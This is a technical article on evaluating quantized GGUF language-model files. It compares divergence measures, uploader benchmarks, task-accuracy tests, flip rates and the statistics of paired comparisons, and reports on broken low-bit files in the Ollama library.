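An average can hide rare, large errors, so the percentiles are worth checking too. At Q4_K_M, the probability of the actual token fell by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but at 1% of positions it fell by at least 19.6 points. The percentiles also show whether the changes resemble symmetric noise, as they do at Q8_0, where the best 1% of positions gained at least 3.5 points and the worst 1% lost about as much. At Q2_K, the best 1% gained at least 25.9 points, but the worst 1% lost at least 87.2. The llama.cpp documentation treats this kind of imbalance as a sign that the model has actually become worse.

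These results support the case against relying on bit width. Without an importance matrix, a 4.34 GiB Q4_0 file had a divergence of 0.072 and a 4.37 GiB Q4_K_S file had 0.043. An importance matrix lowered the Q4_K_S figure to 0.032, so divergence varied by a factor of more than two among three files of almost the same size. At Q2_K, the matrix reduced divergence by about a quarter, from 0.445 to 0.332. The test may somewhat overstate the benefit, since both the matrices and the test text came from WikiText. Matrices made from 1,000 to 10 million tokens of calibration text gave nearly the same result.

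Comparing a file with the original is also precise. The perplexities of Q6_K and Q5_K_M, 6.253 and 6.289, differ by less than either one's margin of error. Their divergences from the original, 0.0055 and 0.0108, differ by more than 60 times the larger of their margins of error. Much of this precision comes from comparing the models position by position. The change in perplexity also separates the two files when the program calculates it that way.

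However, some of the divergence at the smallest values comes from the measurement itself. When llama.cpp's developers compared the 16-bit model with its own saved probabilities, the divergence was 0.0006, about 40% of the figure for Q8_0. They attribute this in the documentation to the compression of the saved file. In another test, on an ordinary processor and with a different version of the program, they compared two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. The divergence was 0.000025, but the top tokens still differed at about one position in 400.

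Small differences like these can change a whole answer. If top tokens disagreed independently and as often as on WikiText, a 200-token answer from the Q8_0 file would match the original's word for word less than 1% of the time, even if both programs always picked the top token. Answers from the two 16-bit formats would match each other about 59% of the time. Text that a model writes itself is usually more predictable, so the real figures are probably higher. But a different answer isn't necessarily worse, and the comparison doesn't show whether it is.

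It also can't detect some of the faults that Patodiya found in distributed files. The source code shows that the second run takes its tokens from the saved file, so a quantized file with the wrong rule for splitting text would still receive correctly split text. And WikiText contains no conversations, so a missing chat template doesn't affect the result.

### localbench's comparison of uploaders

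localbench, a newsletter by the pseudonymous oobabooga, applies the same idea to files that others published. It has no apparent stake in their ranking, so its results count as an independent evaluation.

localbench's *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark* describes the method. The test text has about 250,000 tokens in six categories: coding, general chat, tool calling (in which the model asks another program to do something), science, non-Latin scripts, and long documents of up to about 30,000 tokens. Each sample is a full conversation, formatted with the chat template from the model's official release. The reference is a BF16 copy from Unsloth, which loses nothing compared with the developer's weights.

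localbench scores the tokens of the prompt, and the models generate nothing. For each position a modified llama.cpp returns the 40 most probable tokens from each model. localbench then computes the divergence over every token that appears in either list. If a token is missing from one list, it receives that list's lowest log-probability minus 2, in place of its true value. The final number is the average over all tokens. localbench also reports top-token agreement.

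localbench's *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark* covers 53 files of a Google model: 27 from the uploader bartowski, 21 from Unsloth, three from lmstudio-community and two from ggml-org, the organization behind llama.cpp. It ranks them by a Pareto frontier, the set of files for which no smaller file has a lower divergence. All four uploaders' Q8_0 files were identical. Below 8 bits, Unsloth and bartowski shared the frontier, with neither ahead at every size. Of Unsloth's nine "UD" files, which use its own mixes of bit widths, eight were on the frontier. The ninth, UD-IQ3_XXS, lost to another UD file of the same size.

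The shared Q8_0 was the only file from ggml-org or lmstudio-community to reach the frontier, and localbench tells readers to avoid both sources. That advice is harsher than the evidence supports. Apart from Q8_0, it rests on one file from ggml-org and two from lmstudio-community, and a file can miss the frontier by a tiny margin.

At Q8_0, the files were the same whichever uploader they came from, but divergence varied with the type of text. It was 0.069 on science, 0.078 on tool calling, 0.222 on non-Latin scripts and 0.466 on long documents. localbench found the same pattern at every size, with the most divergence on long documents and non-Latin scripts and the least on science and tool calling.

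A second comparison, *Qwen 3.6 27B GGUF Quality Benchmark* (oobabooga, 2026), applied the method to 87 files from seven uploaders: bartowski (26), mradermacher (23), Unsloth (21), Jackrong (11), lmstudio-community (3), ubergarm (2) and ggml-org (1). The list of repositories is public, but only paying subscribers can see the results.

### A divergence of 0.466 at 8 bits

On long documents, the Q8_0 file of Gemma 4 31B diverged from its original slightly more than the 2-bit Llama 3 8B diverged from its own original on WikiText. An 8-bit file with that much damage would contradict nearly everything else known about 8-bit quantization, so the result needs an explanation.

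The rule for missing tokens can inflate the divergence. Suppose the original gives a token 1%, and the quantized file gives it just under 0.9%, so it misses a list whose last entry has 0.9%. localbench counts the missing probability as 0.12%, so the token adds 0.021 to the divergence instead of about 0.001. But a divergence of 0.466 would take about 22 such tokens at the average position, more than half of the list. Predictions are rarely spread that evenly, so the rule probably explains only a small part of the result.

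If the runtime cut off long prompts, the comparison would still be fair as long as it cut them at the same place for both models. Prompt length could also matter because some of Gemma's layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, while others attend to the whole text. The model card *gemma-4-31b-it*, from a third-party uploader, claims that rounding the whole-text layers to 4 bits ruins the model's ability to find information far back in the text, and that keeping them at 16 bits restores it. This is an uploader's claim about 4 bits, so it is weak evidence about Q8_0.

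localbench's own experiment with the model's cache is more informative. While it reads, a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in the key-value (KV) cache, normally at 16 bits. localbench's *Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with q8_0 and q4_0 KV cache* left the weights at 16 bits, reduced only the cache to 8 bits and repeated the test on the same machine. Gemma 4 31B had an overall divergence of 0.108, and Qwen 3.6 27B had 0.024. Since the method was the same for both, it doesn't inflate every model's result. Gemma's predictions seem unusually sensitive to small numerical changes. Length matters too, because nearly all the damage to the Qwen models was in long documents.

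The most likely explanation is therefore that tiny errors, which would barely affect a short text, grow over thousands of tokens in a sensitive model. The choice of tokens to score may also contribute. A long document is mostly text the user supplied, and chat models learn mainly to produce replies, so their predictions for it may be less stable. *Displacement Is Not Direction* avoids this problem by scoring only the reply's tokens.

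Two further results would help settle the matter. The first is a control run comparing the 16-bit model with itself on different hardware or with different batch settings, which would show how much of the 0.466 appears without quantization. localbench's published method includes no such run. The second is how the divergence is distributed across positions. If one position in 20 had a divergence of about 9.3 and the rest had none, the mean would be 0.466, but most of the document would be unaffected.

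Outsiders can't easily run these checks. localbench has published its change to llama.cpp, but its method page doesn't link to the test text, and a reader has asked in a comment there whether the text or the test program is available. One advantage of keeping the text private is that uploaders can't calibrate their files on it.

### How much the number depends on the test

localbench attributes its high values to realistic, longer inputs, and says that tests on Wikipedia text with windows of about 2,000 tokens usually give 0.01 to 0.03 for Q4_K_M. The Qwen test on huy-rocks.vercel.app falls between the two approaches, with Wikipedia text but windows of 8,192 tokens.

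| Test | Model | Text | Divergence at Q8_0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | Llama 3 8B | WikiText-2, 512-token windows | 0.0014 |
| huy-rocks.vercel.app | Qwen3.6 27B | WikiText, 8,192-token windows | 0.020 |
| localbench | Gemma 4 31B | Science prompts | 0.069 |
| localbench | Gemma 4 31B | Long documents, up to about 30,000 tokens | 0.466 |

The increase down the table fits localbench's explanation but doesn't prove it, because the model changes as well. The blogger also stored the cache at 8 bits for both the original and the quantized files, which may have added some divergence. Only the last two rows use the same file and software, and the difference in text alone changes the result almost sevenfold.

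Even within one test, small gaps mean little. The divergences are 0.0274 for mradermacher's Q6_K and 0.0278 for Unsloth's, with no margins of error, and Unsloth's file has the higher top-token agreement. The blogger still calls mradermacher's file a clear winner. The difference between Q4_K_M (0.070) and Q3_K_M (0.129) is much easier to trust.

Arithmetic can also distort small divergences. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that converting the models' raw scores from FP16 to BF16 before the calculation changed the reported 8-bit divergences for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by 31% to 124%.

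A fixed divergence threshold for a good file is therefore hard to defend. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) added increasing amounts of noise to six models and found that all six kept their original accuracy while the divergence stayed below 0.01. By that standard, the Q6_K file of Llama 3 8B passes on WikiText, but the Q8_0 file of Gemma 4 31B fails in every category for which localbench gives a figure. Divergence is most useful for comparing files of one model on the same text with the same software. A user who works with long documents should choose a text of similar length.

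## The case for testing each file on tasks

Divergence measures how much a file's predictions have changed, but not whether its answers are worse. Someone who wants to use a file for programming or mathematics can check this directly by giving the file and the original model the same problems and counting the correct answers. Both have to write out their answers, so small errors can build up over a long solution, as they would in normal use.

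### The Kaitchup's tests of GGUF files

Benjamin Marie, who writes the newsletter The Kaitchup, ran a series of such tests in 2026, mostly on files that other people had uploaded. The first round, published in his article *Lessons from GGUF Evaluations*, covered about a dozen files of two very large models, Qwen3.5 397B and MiniMax M2.5, which has 230 billion weights. Complete benchmarks would have taken too long, so Marie used 750 questions: 500 from MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), 100 from LiveCodeBench (programming), 100 from Math-500 and 50 from GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). He ran the files in llama.cpp at temperature 0, so that the program always picked the most probable token.

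Marie reports the relative increase in errors. If the original gets 10 of 100 questions wrong and the quantized file gets 15 wrong, the increase is 50%. He published most of his scores as charts, but Unsloth, which made many of the files, repeats some of the numbers in its guides to the two models, *Qwen3.5* and *MiniMax-M2.5*. The values marked "about" in the table are calculated from the published ones.

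| Model | File | Score | Change in points | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | Original | 81.3% | | |
| Qwen3.5 397B | UD-Q4_K_XL | 80.5% | −0.8 | 4.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | UD-Q3_K_XL | 80.7% | −0.6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | TQ1_0 | about 78% | about −3.4 | 18.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Original | about 74% | | |
| MiniMax M2.5 | UD-Q4_K_XL | about 68% | −6.0 | 22.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | IQ4_NL, MXFP4_MOE and UD-IQ2_XXS | 64.5–64.9% | about −9 | 33–35% |

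The 4-bit Qwen file got six more questions wrong than the original model, while the best 4-bit MiniMax file got 45 more wrong than its original. Even TQ1_0, which stores most of Qwen's weights as −1, 0 or 1 and shrinks the model from about 800 GB to 94 GB, lost less accuracy than any MiniMax file in the table. According to The Kaitchup, both models were quantized in broadly the same way, so a user could not have predicted MiniMax's larger losses from the recipe name or the method. MiniMax's 2-bit UD-IQ2_XXS file also did about as well as two of its 4-bit files.

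Unsloth adds that files from two other uploaders, including a Q4_K_M from lmstudio-community, did much worse than its own. Unsloth benefits from that ranking, but Marie made the measurements.

Marie (2026), in *Summary of Qwen3.5 GGUF Evaluations + My Evaluation Method*, extended the tests to Qwen3.5 models with 35, 27 and 9 billion weights, using up to 998 questions. He found the 4-bit files very safe overall and the 3-bit files not always good enough, and he advises against 2-bit files. He also tested two popular "abliterated" versions of the smallest model, which their makers had altered to stop refusing requests. Both did significantly worse at Q6_K than an ordinary Q4_K_L file.

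Marie finds perplexity and divergence useful for showing trends but very hard to interpret. Neither measure shows how much worse a file will be at a particular task, and a perplexity increase of 0.5 can be serious for one model and insignificant for another. He has also seen many quantization methods that preserved perplexity but still produced useless models.

In another test, divergence did separate good files from bad ones. In *Do Qwen3.6 27B quantizations break the pelican?*, Migdał tested quantized files of a 27-billion-weight Qwen model on 120 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Files with a divergence below 0.05 scored close to the original model's 70.8%, and all those above 0.08 scored lower. Q3_K_M scored 73.3%, while the slightly smaller Q3_K_S scored only 54.2%. But Migdał had to run the task test to find those two divergence thresholds.

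The GGUF tests of February and March count as independent evaluations because Marie had not made the files. In June, however, Marie (2026) tested his own files of a newer MiniMax model alongside Unsloth's in *MiniMax M3 GGUF Quantization*. Only paying subscribers can read the detailed results, but he warns users on the model card, The Kaitchup's *MiniMax-M3-GGUF-MoQ*, to avoid one of his files.

Uploaders can also replace a file after someone has tested it. On 5 March, Unsloth's *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks* told users to download four of the Qwen3.5 models again because the company had improved its quantization method. Marie expects the new files to be better but notes that this is not guaranteed.

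### Making the two runs comparable

A difference in score measures the effect of quantization only if everything else is the same. The quantized model and the original have to be tested with the same prompts, chat template, runtime, decoding settings and scoring program. The tester also has to run the original, because a score copied from the developer's announcement may come from a different setup.

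The scoring program alone can change a result more than quantization does. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports that a 16-bit model's GSM8K accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% when the same output text was scored with a different rule for extracting the final answer.

The runtime and time limit matter too. *Benchmarking Quantized LLMs for Local Coding Agents Part 3* (Schwartz, 2026) gives early results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on programming tasks. The best score, 46.0% of tasks solved, came from a run in vLLM. Among the GGUF files, Q8_0 and Q5_K_M scored higher than the 16-bit version. But the 16-bit version hit the time limit much more often, so its lower score may partly reflect its speed.

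Limits on answer length can penalize the quantized file. In *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, Migdał found that a 2-bit file used about a quarter more tokens than the original on programming tasks that both had solved. Two 1-bit files often reasoned until they reached the limit and returned no answer. Marie allowed 32,000 tokens per answer, which he considers enough to show how errors accumulate in most uses.

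Temperature 0 removes most of the randomness, but it may not match how people run the model. MiniMax, for example, recommends a temperature of 1.0. At that setting the program samples tokens at random, so the tester should run each model several times. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, note that answers can vary between machines even at temperature 0, so it helps to run the original model twice.

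Migdał first confirmed that the 16-bit Qwen3.8 27B reproduced the scores its developer had published, which made a fault in his setup unlikely. He then found little difference between the 16-bit model and Unsloth's Q4_K_M file in graduate-level science, instruction following or programming. The 2-bit file did somewhat worse in science and programming but no worse at following instructions, and the 1-bit files scored close to random guessing in science.

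### Flips

Two models with equal scores may have answered different questions correctly. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Abhinav Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft Research used the term "flips" for answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Their flip rate is the share of questions with such a change, so it leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) points to a similar idea in earlier work, a 2021 study by Xu and colleagues that measured "label loyalty" in compressed versions of BERT, an older language model.

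Dutta and colleagues tested mainly the chat versions of Llama 2 and Yi. Their main comparison covered six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original models', but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only 8-bit GPTQ caused a negligible number of flips. In 8-bit and 4-bit versions made with the bitsandbytes library, 12% to 30% of answers flipped on GSM8K, compared with 2% to 4% on TriviaQA, a set of easier factual questions.

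Rounding errors correct nearly as many answers as they spoil, even though a multiple-choice question has one right option and several wrong ones. Dutta and colleagues explain that a model's preference for its first choice over its second is usually weaker when the answer is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily.

Quantizing the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 to 4 bits with GPTQ changed 6.1% of its correct answers on MMLU and 14.4% of its incorrect ones. Suppose the original model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right. The quantized file then loses about 30 correct answers and changes 72 incorrect ones. If a third of those 72 become correct, it gains 24. Accuracy falls by less than one percentage point, although about 54 answers have switched between correct and incorrect.

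Dutta and colleagues argue that users will notice such changes. They had GPT-4 score models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, and models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals. Kübler and colleagues object that flips often occur without any quantization, and that the flip rate alone doesn't show whether a loss is statistically significant. It therefore helps to count gains and losses separately, as *Displacement Is Not Direction* does. Testers still need the flip rate to work out how many questions a test requires.

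### How many questions a test needs

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems. If the original solves 78% of them, the standard error of its score is

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 1,319) ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1 points. This is how much the score would typically vary if the tester drew a new set of similar problems. Suppose the quantized file scores 1.5 points higher. If the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the gain could easily be noise. The same applies to the half-point by which Kurt's Q6_K file beat the original on GSM8K.

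The two scores are not independent, however, because both models answered the same problems. Problems that both solve, or that neither solves, have no effect on the difference between the scores. In 1947 the statistician McNemar proposed a test that uses only the remaining ones, the flips. With a flip rate of 10%, the results might look like this:

| | File right | File wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 973 | 56 |
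| Original wrong | 76 | 214 |

The file gained 76 answers and lost 56, a net gain of 20, or 1.5 points. If quantization neither helped nor harmed the model, each flip would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. With 132 tosses, a split at least as uneven as 76 to 56 occurs about 10% of the time. McNemar's original formula gives a similar result. With b losses and c gains, the statistic is

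(b − c)² / (b + c) = 20² / 132 ≈ 3.0

The test statistic would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The evidence for a real improvement is therefore weak, but it is stronger than it appears when the scores are treated as independent, which would put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at 34%.

Kübler and colleagues, who work at Amazon, use a one-sided version that tests only whether the modified model is worse. They offer it as an add-on for the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program. In one example, they quantized the KV cache and the attention calculations of Llama 3.1 8B, and accuracy fell by 0.79 points across several benchmarks. A drop that large would occur by chance about once in 60,000 tests.

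The same reasoning gives the number of questions a tester needs. When there is no real difference, the variance of the measured one is the flip rate p divided by the number of questions n. For an 80% chance of detecting a true drop d at the 5% level, with a two-sided test,

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × p / d²

| Flip rate | Questions for a 1-point drop | Questions for a 2-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 980 |
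| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 |

A one-sided test reduces these numbers by about a fifth. Testers can also leave out questions that are unlikely to flip, since those take time to run but add little information. Kübler and colleagues cut MMLU-Pro nearly in half this way and kept most of the flips.

If 10% of answers flip, a test on all of GSM8K can reliably detect a drop of about 2.4 points, and a test on Marie's 750 questions can detect one of about 3.2. MiniMax's 6-point loss is therefore very unlikely to be chance, and it would be detectable even if 20% of the answers had flipped. The 4-bit Qwen file's measured loss of 0.8 points is consistent with a true loss of anywhere from zero to about 3 points.

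Marie cautions that 1,000 questions are far from enough for certainty, and he treats changes of up to about 10% in the number of errors as not especially meaningful. That threshold works better for models that make more errors. The original Qwen3.5 397B got about 140 questions wrong, so a 10% increase is 14 more errors. For a model that got only 5% of the 750 wrong, a 10% increase would be about four more errors, far too few to separate from chance.

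### Showing that two models are equivalent

Uploaders and researchers often want to claim that a quantized model is as good as the original. Failing to find a significant drop doesn't prove this, because a small enough test will rarely find one. Singh recommends choosing a margin before the test, such as 2 points, and then showing that the true difference lies within it. This takes two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss larger than the margin and the other to rule out a gain larger than it.

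Singh estimated how many questions this takes from the flip rates in 1,707 published comparisons, each between a quantized model and its original on one task. The formula is meant to give two equivalent models an 80% chance of passing. But it gives each of the two tests a 20% chance of failing, so both pass only 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 39% more questions, as the last column shows.

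| Benchmark | Median flip rate | Questions for a 2-point margin, Singh | For a true 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 |

Harder benchmarks don't necessarily need more questions. GPQA is harder than MMLU, but its answers flip less often. Still, GPQA Diamond, the subset that Marie and Migdał use, has only 198 questions, which is too few for a 2-point margin on its own.

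The median flip rate in these comparisons was about five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 of them, the quantized model and the original had identical scores, but some answers had flipped in 128 of those. The comparisons come from an archive of community-made quantizations of 2023-era models and from Red Hat's tests of its own Llama 3.1 files, so they may not represent the files people download today.

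Singh also audited published claims that a compressed model matches its original. The 16 eligible claims came from research papers, official model cards and software vendors' documentation. None stated a margin in advance or included the question-by-question results an outsider would need to repeat the comparison. Five gave too little information, or the wrong kind, for Singh's calculation. Of the other 11, ten had enough questions for a 2-point margin by Singh's formula. The original GPTQ paper fell short, with 1,838 questions against an estimated 2,010, though that estimate depends on a flip rate Singh had to assume. Because the formula underestimates how many questions are needed, slightly more of the 11 claims may fall short.

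In a controlled experiment in the same paper, Singh quantized four models to 4 bits with GPTQ and AWQ, using five samples of calibration text, and tested each version on MMLU and GSM8K. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method scored higher depended on the calibration sample. For the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5, the two methods averaged 74.28% and 73.70% on GSM8K, but 17.7% of the time one was right and the other wrong. A single test of one GPTQ file and one AWQ file is therefore weak evidence about which method is better.

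Singh has published the software package, flipeval, along with the tables of required sample sizes and the experiment's question-by-question results. Singh asks anyone who claims equivalence to state a margin, run the paired test, report the flip rate next to the change in score, compare the number of questions used with the number required, and publish the result for every question. These methods need answers that are clearly right or wrong, so they don't apply directly to essays or conversations.

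### The cost in time and memory

Running Marie's 750 questions took 10 to 20 hours per file on rented H200 processors at $2.59 an hour, so each file cost at least $26 to $52 to test. At the same speed, the 7,800 questions needed to detect a 1-point drop would take roughly 100 to 210 hours per file, and the original model would need to be tested too. llama.cpp is slow when it handles many requests at once. vLLM is much faster, but its support for GGUF files is experimental, and Marie notes that its results could differ from what llama.cpp users see.

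Long answers make testing more expensive. Marie left programming out of the MiniMax M3 tests because 100 LiveCodeBench problems would have cost at least $200 per file. Migdał spent about $3,000 testing one 27-billion-weight model. The programming benchmark cost $804 for the original and $502 for the Q4_K_M file, plus $759 for the environments in which the models did the tasks. The science and instruction-following tests together cost about $80 for the original.

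Memory is often the greater obstacle for home users. The original Qwen3.8 27B takes up 55 GB, more than twice the memory of a 24 GB graphics card, and the original MiniMax M2.5 takes up 457 GB. If someone else publishes the original model's result for each question, a user can make a paired comparison by running only the quantized file with the same settings. Singh estimates that these results take up only a few megabytes for a benchmark of a few thousand questions.

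A quicker first step is to look for serious damage, as Patodiya's 30-second screen does. Marie starts with Math-500, which is easy for recent models. If a file loses more than 3% there and reruns confirm the loss, he usually stops testing it. A pass is much less informative, because in his Qwen3.5 tests even the 2-bit files kept roughly the same Math-500 scores, while their results on MMLU-Pro and harder reasoning problems clearly fell.

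## Does the same bit width cost every model and task the same?

The same quantization recipe does roughly the same damage to different models at 8 bits, but not at 2 bits. One 2-bit model may answer almost as well as its original while another, made with the same recipe, produces nothing usable. Bit width alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a 2-bit file.

### Seven files that do not work

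The clearest failures come from Patodiya's census of the Ollama library, where each downloadable version of a model is called a tag. Patodiya chose 15 model lines and tested every tag that could write code and took up no more than 8 GB, for a total of 305 files, 291 of them quantized. A separate sample had 22 files from Hugging Face.

Patodiya tested each file on 15 short Python problems from HumanEval+, a set of 164 problems with strict automatic tests. The 15 came from a pool that 23 working versions of Qwen2.5-Coder had all solved, so a working file should pass nearly all of them. Patodiya flagged a file if it solved at most two while versions of the same model at 6 bits or more typically solved at least eight. Patodiya then ran the flagged files on all 164 problems and called a file non-functional if it solved fewer than 10%.

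Seven of the 305 files (2.3%) were non-functional. Six of them solved no problems, and the other solved six. Four were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B (Q2_K, Q3_K_S, Q3_K_M and Q3_K_L), two were versions of Llama 3.2 1B (Q2_K and Q3_K_S), and one was the Q2_K version of Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights. All seven were among the library's 48 files with 2-bit or 3-bit labels for models of up to 4 billion weights, so about one in seven files in that group were non-functional.

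The broken files ran without crashing and produced text at normal speed, and some of it looked plausible. When asked for a one-line function that returns the length of a string, the Q2_K version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B wrote a stream of unrelated words. The Q3_K_M version wrote a fluent introduction, a function header and a description of the function, but no code.

Seven is a minimum, because the method needs a working high-precision version for comparison. All 12 files of DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, including the 16-bit one, scored between 1 and 6 on the screening test, so Patodiya could not count them. These files lack the setting that controls how text is split into tokens, but other files without it work.

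The screen also detects only near-total failure. When Patodiya tested 66 passing files on more problems, none was non-functional. But the Q2_K version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, which had solved 13 of the 15 screening problems, solved only 10 of 49 others, while a 4-bit version solved 28.

Of the 22 Hugging Face files, 20 worked. The other two lacked a chat template. With the right one, their scores rose from 16 and 18 to 98 and 101 out of 164 problems.

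### Rebuilding the failing files

A file can fail because it is corrupt, because the quantization recipe was poor, or because the bit width is too low for the model. Patodiya rebuilt five Qwen and Phi files without an importance matrix. Each matched Ollama's file in every tensor and failed in the same way, so Ollama's files were not corrupt. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B files rebuilt at 4 and 6 bits with the same tools solved all 15 screening problems.

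Patodiya then added an importance matrix to the Qwen recipe, using one made from WikiText and another made from Python code, and changed nothing else. The table shows the results next to those of the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, which Ollama had also quantized without a matrix.

| Recipe | 3B, Ollama's file (of 164) | 3B, with a matrix (of 164) | 1.5B, Ollama's file (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 0 | 106–113 | 13 |
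| Q3_K_S | 0 | 13–30 | 15 |
| Q3_K_M | 0 | 76–89 | 15 |
| Q3_K_L | 0 | 80–86 | 15 |

For comparison, Ollama's 4-bit version of the 3B model solved 132 problems. The matrix therefore restored much, but not all, of the lost performance in three of the four files. Supplying a matrix also changes how llama.cpp searches for the scales of these types, so the calibration text may not account for all of the improvement.

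The results contradict the bit-width rule in two ways. First, with an importance matrix, the Q2_K file solved more problems than any of the larger Q3 files, and Patodiya has not found out why. Second, the same uncalibrated recipe that broke the 3B model left the 1.5B model working, although quantization usually harms smaller models more. File size alone doesn't explain the 3B model's failure, because Ollama's uncalibrated Q4_0 file solved all 15 screening problems at 1.8 GB, barely more than the 1.7 GB of the broken Q3_K_L file.

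Phi-3.5-mini recovered less. The newer mix of tensor types raised its Q2_K score from 0 to 21 problems, and an importance matrix raised it to 37, compared with 74 for Ollama's 4-bit file. Patodiya didn't rebuild the two Llama 3.2 1B files because Meta restricts access to the weights. Unsloth's calibrated versions of them also failed, solving 1 and 4 of the 15 screening problems, so a missing matrix may not explain their failure.

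Patodiya's rebuilds confirmed that missing calibration was to blame for most of the failing Qwen and Phi files, as a GitHub user who reproduced one of the failures had suggested. An earlier version of the paper had concluded that Ollama's conversions were defective, because calibrated files from the uploader bartowski worked. But bartowski had also used a different recipe. Anyone who rebuilt the failing files with their original recipe would have broken them again.

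The effect of missing calibration can also be mistaken for a limit of 2-bit models in general. Patodiya points to a study in which an Ollama Q2_K version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored 0% on a code-completion test, which the study attributed to low precision. Patodiya hasn't confirmed which file the study used, but a calibrated Q2_K file of the same model solves about two thirds of the problems in HumanEval+.

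Patodiya has released the screen and the rebuilding scripts as a tool called quantcheck, and proposes that registries run it before publishing a file. A file would pass if it solved at least nine of the 15 problems and its perplexity was not many times the original's. A flagged file that was not a suspect would have to solve at least 17 of the full 164 problems. For a suspect, the registry would build a calibrated version and withhold that bit width if the new file also failed. In October 2026, Patodiya again downloaded the five failed files that quantcheck's scripts had been used to rebuild, and Ollama was still serving the failed versions unchanged.

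### Word meanings in small models

Files that pass such a screen can still have lost knowledge. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested Ollama's or Unsloth's GGUF files of 27 models with 0.35 to 14 billion weights. In one task the model had to use each of 429 rare English words, such as "recondite" and "pusillanimous", in sentences, and in the other it had to define the word. A program scored the definitions against lists of synonyms. As a check, a language model graded all 98,409 definitions, and the losses it measured differed from the program's by 2.5 points on average.

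The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, for a selection of the models.

| Model | Weights | Definitions, original | Definitions, Q2_K | Word used, original | Word used, Q2_K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 1.0B | 84% | 48% | 91% | 89% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2B | 82% | 32% | 89% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 87% | 29% | 78% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.1B | 89% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
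| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2B | 89% | 77% | 96% | 92% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8B | 91% | 52% | 94% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6B | 90% | 87% | 95% | 91% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2B | 89% | 87% | 99% | 98% |

Damage from quantization can go unnoticed when a model's sentences stay as fluent as before. The original version of Granite-4.0-H-1B, a small IBM model, correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. The Q2_K file's output stated that "dirge" was not an English word, but also used it in a grammatical sentence about taking "a dirge through Europe".

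Using a word that is already in the prompt is easier than defining it, so the gap could reflect only the difficulty of the tasks. To check, Singh and colleagues repeated the test with 100 common words. Granite lost 44% of its definitions of rare words and 12% of those of common words, and the smaller loss could be chance. The researchers suggest that rare words appear less often in training and that models store their meanings with less redundancy, but they didn't examine the weights.

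Quantization starts to damage smaller models at higher bit widths. At Q4_K_M, none of the 27 models with at least a billion weights lost a significant share of its definitions. The smaller Q4_K_S files of three models lost 3% to 6%. Two of the three models with fewer than a billion weights lost 8% to 19% in their 4-bit files. At 3 bits, 22 of 51 files lost a significant share, mostly 4% to 8%, but Qwen2.5-3B lost 47% at Q3_K_M and the 350-million-weight Granite lost 60% at Q3_K_S. At Q2_K, every tested model with fewer than two billion weights lost between 20% and 67%.

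Model size predicted the loss much better than vocabulary size did. The rank correlation with retained definitions was 0.72 for model size and 0.12 for vocabulary size. But Phi-4-mini lost far more than Llama-3.2-3B. The correlation also excludes the 2-bit files of Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3 and Phi-3.5, which had stopped working.

The loss also depended on who uploaded the quantized model. At Q2_K, Ollama's version of Llama-3.2-1B lost 61% of its definitions and Unsloth's lost 44%. The rise in perplexity didn't indicate how many definitions a model had lost. It was similar for Qwen2.5-7B (45%) and Granite-4.0-H-1B (48%), but Qwen lost 4% of its definitions and Granite lost 44%.

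### Model size and training

Large models have the same advantage on academic benchmarks. In *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) quantized Qwen3 models of several sizes with GPTQ, AWQ and plain rounding. The table gives the base models' MMLU scores under AWQ, on a scale where guessing would score about 25.

| Model | Original | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
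|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 52.3 | 52.3 | 47.3 | 26.5 | 24.5 |
| 1.7B | 61.0 | 60.6 | 57.5 | 40.5 | 24.9 |
| 4B | 73.0 | 72.8 | 69.2 | 51.6 | 25.3 |
| 8B | 76.7 | 76.6 | 73.8 | 57.7 | 24.8 |
| 14B | 80.7 | 80.7 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 23.8 |

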